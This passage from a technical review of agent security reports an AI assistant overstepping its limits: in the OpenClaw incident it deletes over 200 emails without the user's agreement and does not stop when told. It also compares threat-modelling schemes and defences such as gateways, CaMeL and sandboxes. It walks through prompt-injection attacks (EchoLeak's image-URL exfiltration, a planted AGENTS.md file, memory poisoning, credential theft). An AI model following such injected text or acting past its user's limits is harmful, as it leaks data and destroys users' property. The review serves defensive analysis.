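Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) used a similar scheme to sort the literature on agent security in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*. They screened 743 records, kept 85 papers and sorted the vulnerabilities into four layers. The perception layer receives input, the brain layer reasons and plans, the action layer calls tools and runs code, and the interaction layer handles communication with other agents and shared stores.

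They found that 56 papers covered the perception layer, 35 the brain, 24 the interaction layer and only 4 the action layer, with some papers counted more than once. They attribute the imbalance partly to convenience, since a researcher can test prompt injection through a model's ordinary interface but needs a working agent to test a sandbox escape. Four looks too low, because their table of vulnerability types lists nine studies for the action layer. Even with nine, it would be the least studied layer, although it is where an agent changes files, sends messages and spends money.

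Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, sorts 116 papers into a grid. One side has seven layers: foundation model, reasoning, memory, tool execution, coordination between agents, the ecosystem of outside software, and governance. The other side measures the time between the arrival of an attack and the harm it does:

- T1: both happen within one call to the model.
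- T2: both happen within one session.
- T3: the attack waits in memory for a later session.
- T4: sessions set no limit, either because behaviour drifts slowly or because a backdoor in the model waits for a trigger.

By these definitions, the email assistant's leak belongs in T2 because it takes at least two calls to the model. A leak caused by a planted note belongs in T3. The note would be planted in one session and the leak would happen in another, so an investigator would need logs that connect the two.

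Chu assigned papers to cells 144 times. Only 9 of these assignments (6.3%) fall in the six cells that combine the three highest layers with the two slowest classes, although those cells make up 21% of the grid. Chu says these neglected cells contain the most severe threats, but he survey counted papers and did not score severity. One person did all the coding. Recoding the eight least certain papers changed the total for these cells by at most two.

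*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 50 papers by six properties: the kind of failure, the stage of development, the trust boundary, the resources at risk, where the control is applied and the type of evidence. Unlike the other two schemes, it separates the trust boundary from where the control is applied. The trust boundaries include the ones between outside content and the agent, between planning and execution, and between memory and future sessions. Controls can act on the prompt, planner, tool or runtime, or work through the supply chain, auditing or governance.

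Recording attacks and defences separately shows that research on each concentrates on different places. The boundary between content and agent was the most studied, with 17 of the 50 papers. But of the twelve defence systems Chen and colleagues compared, eleven at least partly controlled the use of tools, six at least partly isolated untrusted input, and none protected the integrity of memory.

### The email assistant on three maps

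The table places the leak in SAIF, in MAESTRO's later guide and in the scheme by Chen and colleagues.

| | SAIF | MAESTRO | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model follows the outsider's line | Prompt injection, in input handling and the model | Prompt injection, in layer 1 | Boundary between content and agent |
| The gateway fetches the record and sends it out | Rogue actions and sensitive data disclosure, in the agent and its tools | Tool misuse, in layer 3; confused deputy, in layers 3, 6 and 7 | Boundaries between planning and execution, and between agent and tool |
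| Recommended place for a control | Input and output handling, the agent's permissions, user approval | Each point where data crosses a trust boundary | Prompt, planner or tool |
| Matching parts of the assistant | Orchestrator, tool gateway, a new human approver | Any component next to a boundary | Orchestrator or tool gateway |

An analyst can reach the gateway using any of the three maps, but only through the second row. An analyst who classifies the leak as prompt injection and stops there would work on input handling in SAIF, the foundation model in MAESTRO and the prompt in the third scheme. Work in those places would not limit what the gateway can fetch or send. As with the category lists, the place an analyst finds depends on which risk they look up first, which is a weakness of the maps.

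Of the three, only *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* includes a step that would directly reveal why the gateway cannot yet check permissions. It tells analysts to trace how the identity of users and agents passes through the system and find where it is lost. In the email assistant, it is lost at flow 8, between the orchestrator and the gateway. The guide's instructions on trust boundaries then tell analysts to ask whether the caller may perform the action.

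These questions do not depend on the seven layers. An analyst could ask them of the data-flow diagram and get the same answer.

The guide helps less with mitigating threats than with finding them. Its register of mitigations records each control's type, status, effectiveness and cost, and the threats it addresses, but not where the control sits in the system. The guide requires at least one preventive and one detective control for every serious threat. The company could meet that rule for prompt injection with a mail filter and a log of blocked messages, but the gateway would still send out any record the model requested.

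### Where a layer is too coarse

In MAESTRO, the orchestrator and the tool gateway are both in layer 3. If a report says the assistant needs a control in layer 3, an engineer could improve how the orchestrator parses the model's replies and consider the job done. The outside sender and the employee are both in layer 7, although the attack depends on the system confusing the two.

The perception layer in the survey by Hossain and colleagues is even broader, covering user commands, retrieved documents, tool results and messages from other agents. In the assistant, this layer includes both the employee's task and the outsider's email, along with saved notes and customer records.

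Layers can also be hard to apply consistently. Hossain and colleagues place memory poisoning in the brain layer in their tables but in the interaction layer in their text. They place knowledge-base corruption in the interaction layer in one table and in the brain layer in another. They also say there are 13 types of vulnerability, but one table lists 15 and the other 14. These may be editing errors, but they are easy to make because an attack on memory involves a write by one part of the system and a read by another, and anyone using a scheme with one main layer per attack has to choose between the two parts.

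The two versions of MAESTRO differ in a similar way. Huang lists tool misuse under layer 7, the agent ecosystem, while the later guide puts it in layer 3. For the email assistant, an analyst using the later guide would look for tool misuse at the gateway, while one using Huang's version would look at the people who send messages.

Chu puts almost the same attack in two layers. In one example, an instruction hidden in an email makes an agent forward a thread to all of the user's contacts. Chu assigns this to the reasoning layer, where the suggested defences include checking the agent's plan before it runs. Elsewhere, Chu assigns instructions hidden in emails to the tool layer, where the defences include sandboxes, limited permissions and human confirmation. A team that chose its defences by layer could end up with either set.

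### Does the layer determine the defence?

Chu makes a strong claim for the seven layers, that decisions about where to place a defence follow from the layer. The main support is a theorem. Suppose a defence *d* reads only the data of layer *i*, and an attack *a* changes only the data of a different layer *j*. Then:

P(*d* raises an alert | *a*) = P(*d* raises an alert | no attack)

The defence responds only to the data it reads, and the attack changes none of that data. The defence therefore behaves exactly as it would without the attack and cannot detect it.

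The theorem is correct, and it rules out a common mistake. Even an incoming mail filter that recognises every malicious email does not protect against an instruction planted in the customer database's delivery notes.

But the theorem is little help in deciding where to put a defence, because its assumptions exclude most attacks that do harm outside the layer they enter. For example, the planted delivery note has to change an outgoing email to leak a record. That changes the data the gateway reads, so the theorem no longer applies to a check on outgoing mail there.

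One of Chu's own examples shows the same thing. A customer sends a support agent a PDF containing an instruction, in microscopic text, to remember that refunds above $500 for a certain user need no verification. The agent saves this to memory and, six weeks later, approves a fraudulent refund of $2,000. The attack enters through a document, stays in memory and causes harm through a tool. Validating new memories might have stopped it, as might requiring a person to approve every refund above $500. The approval rule applies to the refund itself, regardless of how the instruction reached the model.

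The other assumptions are also doubtful for agent systems. The theorem requires the layers to share no data, but a line in an email is first a tool result, then part of the context window, and then a premise in the model's reasoning. Chu defines the foundation layer's data as what training leaves in the model's weights, yet also assigns to that layer the token sequences that a text filter reads. If those tokens count as the layer's data, the same line belongs to at least two layers at once.

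The theorem also applies only to defences that read a single layer. Chu considers this restriction realistic because most deployed defences read only one. The check the email assistant needs most is an exception, since it has to combine a tool call with the identity of the person whose email prompted it.

Chu acknowledges that the theorem leaves out attacks that span layers and defences that read more than one layer. This is a substantial omission, since 5 of the survey's 15 classes of defence, including sandboxes and human review, protect two layers each. Hossain and colleagues also report that sandboxes limit the damage from malicious output "even if upstream reasoning is compromised", so a sandbox can help without detecting the attack on the model.

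Chu also concludes that an attacker can exploit any layer that has no defence of its own, so every layer needs one. This is sensible where an attack route bypasses the other controls, as stealing the email assistant's database key would. It is less convincing where several routes end in the same outgoing email, because one check on that email can cover several entry points.

### Evidence that the maps improve decisions

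A direct test would give two groups of engineers the same system, one with a map and one with a category list, and compare how many attacks their chosen controls stop. Neither Chu nor Chen and colleagues ran such a test. Hossain and colleagues had a second reviewer classify 15 of their papers, and the two reviewers agreed on the vulnerability in 94% of cases. This suggests that trained readers can apply the labels consistently to papers, but it does not show that the labels help an engineer choose a control.

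Most of the support for the maps comes from worked examples by their designers. Chu compares the layers with OWASP's categories on five attacks. Two of these are a fair example of how one OWASP label can cover attacks that need controls in different places. One is a malicious email tool that secretly copied messages to an attacker, and the other is a flaw in GitHub Copilot that let text in project files trigger commands. Chu gives both the OWASP label "insecure plugin design" but places them in different layers. The first calls for checking a tool before the agent loads it, and the second for a sandbox and for marking file contents as untrusted.

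The comparison has weaknesses. It uses OWASP's 2023 list, and OWASP has since split up that category. Chu also chose the labels for attacks that OWASP did not mention. The text classes three further attacks as prompt injection, but the table lists one of them, planting false documents in a store the agent searches, as training data poisoning.

Chen and colleagues analyse a case in which a coding agent reads a GitHub issue that contains hidden instructions, then finds the developer's cloud credentials and sends them to an attacker. They argue that an analyst who calls this indirect prompt injection will think of filters and model training. With their own scheme, they identify three other failures: nobody restricted the agent to the project's files, nobody checked the origin of the tool server, and the logs did not link the theft of the credentials to the message that sent them out.

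Acting on the first finding would have helped, because an enforced restriction to the project's files would have kept the credentials out of reach. Acting on the third would help an investigator afterwards. Acting on the second probably would not have changed the outcome, since there is no sign in the case that the tool server was malicious, and a server with a verified origin would have delivered the same issue with the same hidden instructions. A team that treated all three findings as equally urgent could work on signing software and leave the credentials readable.

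## Where a control can stop a harmful action

The email assistant's leak passes through the mail service, the orchestrator, the model and the tool gateway. The company could add a control at any of them, with different information available at each. A filter on incoming mail can check the whole message, but it runs before the model proposes any tool calls. The gateway receives those calls without the message that prompted them.

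### Complete mediation and least privilege

Two principles from the 1970s, complete mediation and least privilege, help in comparing the controls. *Security Design Principles* (2012) traces them to Jerome Saltzer, who listed five design principles in a 1974 article based on his work on Multics, an early computer system with many simultaneous users. A year later, Saltzer and Michael Schroeder expanded the article into a tutorial, whose eight principles include these two.

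*Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* quotes the principle of complete mediation as "every access to every object must be checked for authority". In an agent system, this means every action must pass a check, and a single route around that check is enough to defeat it. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, built a gateway on a separate machine from the agent and tried it with two agent runtimes. When the runtimes' own shell, file and web tools stayed on, the model used them to carry out the sensitive action, and no request reached the gateway.

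Least privilege means that every program and user should operate with only the privileges the job requires. The email assistant needs more privileges if its job is to answer all customer mail than if its job is to answer one particular email.

### Eight places for a control

| Control | Where it acts | What it can check | What it misses | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on incoming content | Flow 2 (flows 4 and 11 need their own) | The full text of a message | Attacks in unfamiliar wording; later tool calls | Rejects honest mail that resembles an attack |
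| Model training | The model | Everything in the context window | Who really wrote each part | Refuses some legitimate tasks |
| Separation of trusted and untrusted data | The orchestrator, before flow 6 | The source of each piece of text | Whether the text is true | Hinders tasks in which an email determines the next step |
| Check on tool calls | Flow 8 | The tool and its arguments | Whose request led to the call | Blocks unusual but legitimate calls |
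| Narrower credentials | Flow 9 | Which records a key opens | What happens to a record after the lookup | Blocks work that needs several records |
| Isolated execution | Around the gateway and its tools | Files, programs and network addresses | Harm done through permitted tools | Breaks tools that need wider access |
| Limits on outgoing messages | Flow 12 | The recipient and the text | Reworded data; other ways out | Blocks some legitimate replies |
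| Human approval | Between the gateway and the mail service | Whatever the screen shows | Whatever the screen omits | Takes time and attention |

Filters and training both depend on recognising malicious instructions, but the text alone may not show whether an instruction is malicious. A request for another customer's record is an attack if it comes from a stranger but may be routine if it comes from someone who manages both accounts.

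Training also produces uneven results. Kodathala ran eight attack scenarios on 15 models and found refusal rates between 38% and 100%. The most expensive model refused only half of the attacks. Each scenario accounts for 12.5 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little, but the range is wide enough to make the choice of model an unreliable control.

Narrower credentials work even when an attacker has deceived the model. However, limiting each lookup to the sender's own record gives attackers a reason to forge a customer's address, so the mail service would have to verify the sender's address. A customer who writes from a new address would also have to wait for an employee to help.

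Isolated execution would not stop this leak, which uses only the customer database and the mail service. The assistant needs both for its work.

A check on outgoing text can miss a record that the model has reworded. The gateway could instead keep a list of the records it has read in a session and send mail only to a customer who owns all of them. In the present design, this would block every reply once the gateway had read two customers' records in the same session, so the company would need to start a fresh context for each email. Pirch and colleagues similarly suggest giving each tool call only the data it needs. They also want the same limits on every way out of an agent, including web requests, chat messages and shell commands, because an attacker who finds one closed can try another.

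A human approver could notice that a reply about a late delivery contains somebody else's address, but only if the screen shows the recipient, the message and the owner of the record together. If the assistant sends a hundred replies in a morning, an employee is unlikely to read them all carefully. The company could ask for approval only when a reply contains data from a customer record, but it might then miss other harmful messages.

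### Why a gateway may approve a harmful call

A gateway usually compares a tool call with fixed rules, such as which tools the caller may use and with which arguments. Both calls in the leak can pass, because the assistant is allowed to read customer records and to email people who write to the company. The harm comes from reading one customer's record and sending it to another person, and a gateway that checks each call separately doesn't check for that combination.

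A standard access token has a scope, which grants a general permission, such as permission to use a server's tools. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* compares a scope to a key to a building, which does not determine what its holder may do inside. A company therefore also needs rules about particular calls, such as a rule that a finance team's reporting agent may read the ledger but never transfer money.

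Kodathala's gateway checks more than a scope does. Each user signs every message with a secret key, and the gateway links the agent's next tool calls to the user who sent the latest verified message. It then checks that user's role and each call's arguments, including file paths, web addresses and recipients. The agent can neither read nor change the rules. A claim in the context window that the owner approved an action does not change whose permissions apply.

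With this gateway, none of the attacks in the eight scenarios succeeded against any of the 15 models. Kodathala also tested the gateway on the banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. The gateway blocked all seven of the attacker's tool calls that the agents attempted, but it also blocked one legitimate payment to a recipient the user had not paid before. A comparison defence that marks untrusted text for the model let two attacks through.

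These results are good, but the email assistant is a harder case. The latest verified message comes from the employee, who asked the assistant to answer the morning's mail and has the right to read every record. The gateway would therefore treat the attacker's lookup as the employee's. Kodathala acknowledges that identity checks do not constrain an injection that acts with the current user's own authority, so only the rules on arguments could stop it. A list of approved recipients would help little, because the assistant must answer people who may never have written before. Kodathala also accepts that a series of permitted calls can together cause harm.

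### The confused deputy

David C's description of language models as "inherently confusable" deputies builds on the idea of the confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority for someone else. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with a story about a compiler that had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The compiler also let users choose a file for its debugging output. One user chose the billing file in the same directory. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

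The compiler had no way to use its own permission for the statistics but the user's permission for the debugging output. The email assistant has the same fault because its gateway uses one database key for every lookup, no matter who triggered it.

This can happen without any component breaking its own rules. The mail service delivers a genuine email. The orchestrator includes the email because the employee asked for help with it. The gateway receives a correctly formed call from the orchestrator, and the database returns a record to the holder of a valid key. The model follows the wrong instruction, which the company should expect of a model. The fault is at flow 8, between the orchestrator and the gateway, where the system loses the record of who made the request.

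The engineers who own these components could each test their own and find nothing to fix, even though the fix needs work from both the orchestrator's team and the gateway's team. An analysis that assigns each risk to a single component can miss this work or give it to a team that can't do it alone.

Delegation makes the origin of a request harder to trace. Suppose the email assistant can ask a second agent to issue refunds. The refund agent can verify that the request came from the assistant, but not whether an employee or a line in a customer's email caused it. If the refund agent then asks a payment agent to send the money, the payment agent can verify only that the request came from the refund agent. Chen and colleagues describe authority as passing between user, planner, memory, tools and host "with uncertain fidelity" at each step.

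Shared identities also make an investigation harder. Tigera gives the example of two hundred agents that share one client identity behind a single host application. After a token is misused, investigators can identify the client from the logs, but not which agent made the decision or for whom.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* addresses part of this problem by forbidding servers from accepting access tokens issued for a different service. Accepting such tokens can make a later service's logs show the wrong source. The rule lets each service identify its immediate caller, but a service would also need a verifiable record of the earlier steps to identify the original requester. With that record, the receiving agent could allow only actions that both the original requester and the immediate caller are permitted to perform.

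For the email assistant, even a perfect chain of identities would lead back to the employee, so the gateway also needs information about which text influenced the call.

### Tracking data and fixing the plan

Some designs try to preserve that information. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proposes one called CaMeL. It uses two models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that executes instructions one at a time.

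1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but none of the untrusted data, and writes a short program for the task.
2. A quarantined model, which cannot call tools, extracts values such as an order number from untrusted text.
3. The interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against security rules.

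For each email, the email assistant's program might look up the sender's record, draft a reply and send it to the sender. The attacker's line cannot add a second lookup because the program is written before the quarantined model reads the email. The line could still corrupt a value, for example if the program takes the customer's name from the body of the email. The interpreter would then retrieve the wrong record, but a rule that a record may be sent only to its owner would block the reply.

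On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the defence. That loss is modest for a control that doesn't depend on recognising malicious text. It would be larger for open-ended work, because the privileged model cannot write the whole plan in advance if an employee says "do whatever this email asks". Someone also has to write the security rules, and CaMeL does not prevent an email from making a summary false.

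Kodathala objects that designs such as CaMeL enforce their rules in the same process, or at least the same trusted environment, as the agent the attacker influences. This matters if one of the agent's tools can change the agent's own software. The remedy is to run the interpreter where none of those tools can modify it, which CaMeL's method does not rule out.

### Four agents tested like operating systems

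Operating systems have long had to run programs that their designers do not trust. Pirch and colleagues argue in their May 2026 study that agent designers face much the same problem. In their comparison, the model corresponds to an untrusted user, the software around it to the kernel (the core of the operating system), and tools to programs' requests to the kernel. The software around the model should therefore enforce its rules even when an attacker controls everything the model writes.

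The study tested four open-source agents with different priorities. OpenClaw offers many features, IronClaw emphasises security, Nanobot has a small code base, and NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a protective wrapper. The attacker could send messages to the agent or supply an add-on, but had no direct access to the computer.

The researchers ran 16 attacks, restoring each agent to a clean state before every run. A monitor in the operating system checked whether the forbidden event had happened, so the result did not depend on the agent's account. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. All four agents used the same open-weight model, Qwen 3.5. The table counts successful attacks out of those that applied to each agent.

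| What the attack tested | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over tools and new code | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Isolation between users and between add-ons | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandbox around the computer | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Limits on outside communication | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Protection of logs | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
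| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

Sandboxes stopped most of the attacks on the computer itself. All five of these attacks succeeded against OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, while NemoClaw's wrapper stopped four. All five attacks on isolation between users still worked against NemoClaw, because a wrapper around the whole agent does not separate users whose data is already mixed together inside it.

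Pirch and colleagues attribute IronClaw's result to its focus on security and its smaller set of features. Nanobot also allowed only seven attacks, although more attacks applied to it. This comparison favours Nanobot somewhat, because the researchers switched on its sandbox, which is off by default.

Two attacks succeeded against all four agents. One obtained another user's data, and the other made the agent message someone who had not contacted it. Together, they resemble the email assistant's leak.

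Pirch and colleagues repeated the attacks on OpenClaw and IronClaw with other models. With GPT-5.5, the number of successful attacks fell from 16 to 5 for OpenClaw, but only from 7 to 6 for IronClaw. They conclude that the choice of model makes little difference to many of the attacks, which fits the IronClaw result better than the OpenClaw one. However, they did little to adapt their prompts to the new models, so a persistent attacker might succeed more often than they did.

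Many of the faults look repairable. Ten of the 16 attacks were blocked by at least one agent, and four more did not apply to IronClaw, partly because it lacks the features they need. Pirch and colleagues say that developers could improve security just by combining protections that already exist. They consider sandboxes and limits on outside communication ready to use. Isolation between tasks needs adaptation, and reliably separating instructions from data inside the model remains an unsolved problem. They did not test an agent with the combined protections, so the benefit is an estimate.

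### Duties that moved in the 2026 MCP revision

The July 2026 revision of MCP changed who has to provide some of these protections. Previously, a server could keep information about a task in a session, a continuing connection with its own identifier. Model Context Protocol (2026) removed sessions so that any copy of a server can answer any request. A server that needs to keep information between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, can now give the model a handle, a short identifier that the model includes as an ordinary argument in later calls.

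The state handle appears in the model's context window, where other text may reveal it or lead the model to use a different one. The server therefore has to check who is presenting the handle. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) recommends checking the handle and the caller's identity together on every call, but labels this guidance non-binding.

The security guidance says that servers must not treat possession of a handle as proof of identity, but only that they "should" tie each handle to a user. This mix of firm and weaker requirements is typical of the protocol. *Compatibility at a Cost* (2026) describes a small core of unconditional requirements and many optional or conditional ones, which help MCP suit very different systems. A product can therefore follow the protocol and still lack a control that its users expect.

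Kale (2026) warns in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that an attacker can use a handle exposed through prompt injection as a valid credential. This works if the server doesn't check who the caller is. If it does check, the attacker also needs the victim's identity, or an agent that already acts for the victim. Servers without any login are more exposed because they can check only that the caller has the handle. Alexander advises them to make handles random and short-lived.

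Sessions had never been a reliable safeguard. Alexander reports that ChatGPT started a new session for every tool call, while most desktop applications kept one until the user closed the program. A server's developer could not know whether a session covered one action, one conversation or several. The revision made explicit a duty that careful developers already had.

Under the new MCP specification, a server may ask the user a question only while it is handling a request from the client, so it can't send unexpected prompts. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, in *The New MCP Specification*, count this and the end of session theft as improvements, but add that developers now have to protect stored state themselves and must not trust unsigned information attached to a request. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns against basing security decisions on client names, because clients report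 these themselves.

Even a server that follows all this advice could leak a record through the email assistant. Suppose the customer database issues a handle for each customer's file and checks that the assistant is allowed to use it. The assistant is allowed to use every customer's handle, so if an injected instruction made it use the wrong one, the request would pass the check. Tying handles to users helps only if the server can identify which customer the assistant is serving.

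### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety method for finding this kind of gap. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed it to study accidents in which every part works as designed but the system as a whole loses control. As Leveson and John Thomas explain in the *STPA Handbook* (2018), the analyst works through four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the dangerous conditions that could lead to them.
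2. Draw the system as controllers that issue commands and receive feedback.
3. Find the conditions under which each command would be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause those unsafe commands, including missing or wrong feedback.

A controller can be a person or a program. It chooses commands based on a process model, which is its representation of the current state of whatever it controls. If the model is wrong, the controller can issue a harmful command even if its logic is correct.

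In step 3, the analyst considers four ways a command can be unsafe. The table shows them for the email assistant's command to send mail.

| Type of unsafe command | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give a necessary command | A customer never receives an urgent warning about a product |
| The controller gives a command that causes harm | The assistant sends a record to someone other than its owner |
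| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | A reply goes out before the employee corrects the address |
| The command stops too soon or continues too long | A bulk mailing carries on after the employee cancels it |

The analyst then asks what information each controller had. The employee controls the assistant by giving it tasks, but the diagram shows no feedback to the employee before a message is sent. The gateway controls access to records, but it receives no information about whose email led to the lookup. The analyst can find both gaps without imagining an attacker or knowing about prompt injection.

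This makes STPA well suited to harm that an agent causes by mistake. If the model misreads an honest question and retrieves the wrong customer's record, there is no attacker to find, but the same feedback is missing. STPA also suits faults that lie between components, because it mainly studies the commands and feedback that connect them. It can also show when a security control creates a new danger, such as a filter that blocks the urgent product warning.

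Searching for attackers works better when the threat is someone deliberately looking for the easiest route. STPA can show that the gateway depends on correct information about the sender, but an analyst still needs security knowledge to work out how someone could forge that information. An attacker may also steal the database key and bypass all the controllers in the drawing. William Young and Leveson extended STPA to deliberate interference as STPA-Sec, which still depends on the analyst's security knowledge.

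Language models also make the fourth step harder, because an engineer can inspect the data that a conventional program uses as its process model but cannot reliably determine how a language model represents the situation. For the email assistant, the analyst can avoid part of this difficulty by treating the model as a source of proposals and the gateway as the controller that must have the right information before it acts.

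## Four agent incidents traced through their components

The email assistant is invented, so its fault is exactly where the diagram shows it. With a real product, outsiders often learn what an attack achieved but not which part of the system let it through. This section takes four incidents from 2025 and 2026 and compares the category each falls under with the component that was later repaired.

The four incidents did widely different amounts of harm. Researchers demonstrated EchoLeak, and there is no sign that anyone used it against a customer. The attack through a Downloads folder reached a real company's computer, but a monitoring product stopped the agent before any code ran. The email deletion and the break-in at Hugging Face did real damage, and no human attacker directed either.

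### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. Before the model replies, a retrieval step searches those sources and adds matching passages to the context window. The security company Aim Labs found that an outsider could exploit this step to extract private data. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the company's first-hand account. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May.

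The attack arrived as an ordinary email. It took effect when the employee asked Copilot a question and the search returned that email, which the employee did not have to open or click on. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study by Reddy and Gujral, describes how the email passed Microsoft's classifier for detecting injected instructions. The orchestrator then put the attacker's text into the same context as the company's files, and the model followed the instructions in it.

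Copilot acted with the employee's own authority. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* notes that Copilot follows strict permission rules, but those rules only control which files the employee may read, so they don't prevent a stranger's email from influencing what happens to a file afterwards. Aim Labs called this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text leads a model to use data that the text's sender could not have accessed. The email assistant's gateway has a similar gap.

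The leak happened on the employee's screen. In the general method Willison (2025) describes, the model writes private data into a web address, and whoever runs the server at that address receives the data when a browser requests it. Willison's version needs the victim to click a link, but Reddy and Gujral explain that in EchoLeak the application fetched images automatically, so no click was necessary. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but the attack bypassed that filter too and sent the request through a Microsoft service that the application's rules allowed.

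This way out involves no tool call, so even a gateway that checked every call perfectly would not have blocked it. The email assistant's diagram also misses this kind of route because it omits the employee's screen.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and told customers they didn't need to do anything. Its official description calls the flaw "AI command injection" and says it results in information disclosure over a network. The description doesn't identify a component, so an outsider can't tell whether Microsoft changed the classifier, the retrieval step, the display or all three.

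The earliest control that would not have depended on recognising a malicious sentence was at retrieval, where Copilot could have kept mail from outside the company out of any context that also contained internal files. That would disrupt ordinary work, because employees often want to compare a customer's email with an internal document. A control on the display would act later but disrupt much less. If the application blocked all loading from outside addresses, including through services that forward requests to them, the data would stay in the model's output.

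EchoLeak counts as prompt injection on a category list, or as goal hijack in OWASP's agentic version. Both labels direct attention to the incoming email, where Microsoft already had a filter, which failed. OWASP's entry on improper output handling would have been more useful, because it leads to the component that displayed the answer.

### An instruction file in a Downloads folder

Coding agents look for an instruction file in the folder where they start. Developers use this file to tell an agent how to build and test a project. It is often named AGENTS.md, which OpenAI's Codex and several other agents read.

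In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported that a customer's coding agent had tried to install a malicious software package mid-session. The instruction came from an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, where the agent had started. David (2026) adds in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that Forever Security stopped the agent before any code ran and could not determine how the file got there. In the company's later tests, similar files hijacked both Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

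There was one real attack, with no known damage, and a set of demonstrations. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) points out that Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents, which gives it an interest in the story. But the mechanism is plausible without the company's word, because reading such files is a documented feature of the agents.

The fault was in the part of the orchestrator that loads configuration, which treats the folder as the user's project and the file as the user's instructions. That is usually reasonable in a folder the developer created, but a Downloads folder contains whatever the browser saves from websites. According to Forever Security, a site can place a file there without a click from the user, choosing both its name and its content. Hernan and colleagues' rule that an analyst should find every writer of a data store would have exposed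 the problem, because public websites can write to the Downloads folder.

The file also persists until somebody deletes it. It takes effect every time somebody starts a session in that folder, whereas a malicious email affects an agent only when the agent retrieves it. Restarting the session, a natural response to strange behaviour, would load the file again.

The agent ran with the developer's permissions, which on most computers are enough to install software and read saved passwords. Any harm would have been to the developer's machine and the systems those passwords give access to.

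The point of entry seems to have changed little since the incident. The npm registry, which distributes JavaScript packages, has removed the malicious package, but the next planted file can name a different one. Forever Security says the route is still open and can't simply be patched, because it relies on the tools' intended behaviour. KIberblick also reports that in September Claude Code began to read AGENTS.md when it finds no instruction file of its own. This is convenient for developers who use several agents, but a single planted file can now affect more agents.

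"Cannot simply be patched" is probably too pessimistic. The configuration loader could ignore instruction files in folders that browsers write to. It could also ask the user to approve each new instruction file and keep a fingerprint of the approved version, as Schneider recommends for tool descriptions. Either check would run before the model received any of the attacker's text, which makes the loader the earliest control point inside the agent system. The drawback of asking for approval is that it adds another prompt for users who already approve too much out of habit. David's advice never to start an agent in a folder you don't control relies on users remembering it every time.

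The label "prompt injection", which most analysts would use here, fits badly because the orchestrator deliberately supplied the file as an instruction. Defences that separate trusted from untrusted text would treat the file as trusted. CaMeL's privileged model never reads untrusted data, but it would read this file if its developers counted project instructions as part of the user's request.

"Supply chain" also fits, because the agent was about to install a malicious package. That label leads to a check on packages at the tool gateway, which would have blocked a package already known to be malicious. But the check happens late, close to where Forever Security's product intervened, and it would not have helped if the file had contained an instruction to do something other than install a package. The prompt-handling category from Zhang and colleagues' audit fits better, because it leads to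 the program that builds the prompt.

### The assistant that forgot to ask first

The third incident involved no attacker. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described on X how her OpenClaw assistant had started to empty her inbox. She had asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she agreed. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

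Yue's real inbox was much larger. Its contents filled the context window, and OpenClaw condensed the earlier part of the session to make room. The condensed version left out the instruction to wait for her agreement. The assistant then deleted more than 200 emails. Yue used her phone to tell it to stop, but it didn't, and she had to run to the computer it was working on.

The input was a large volume of ordinary mail. The fault was in the orchestrator's step for condensing context, because the rest of the system treated the resulting summary as a full replacement for the original text. Pirch and colleagues worry about malicious text surviving this step, but in Yue's case the step lost text it should have kept.

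The assistant used the delete permission Yue had given it, which it needed to tidy her inbox. Her limit on that permission existed only as a sentence in the context window. The tool gateway had no record of the limit, so it could not distinguish a deletion she had approved from one she had forbidden.

Afterwards the assistant told Yue that it had written a rule into its memory to show the plan and get approval before acting. This is better than nothing, because OpenClaw can load saved memory in later sessions. But the limit is again stored as text, and it works only if the model obeys it. The gateway would still carry out a mass deletion without requiring approval.

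The condensing step was the earliest place to prevent the loss. An orchestrator could copy the user's instructions word for word and shorten only the emails. That handles Yue's case well, because her instruction was short and the mail was long. It works less well in a long conversation where the user has changed their mind several times, because the software must work out which limits still apply.

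A confirmation rule at the gateway would act a little later, but still before the first deletion, and would not depend on a summary. If the gateway required the user to confirm each bulk deletion, the emails would remain even if the model forgot the instruction entirely. Yue also needed a stop command that reached the gateway directly. STPA would have identified this need early, because the analyst has to ask what happens if a command continues too long.

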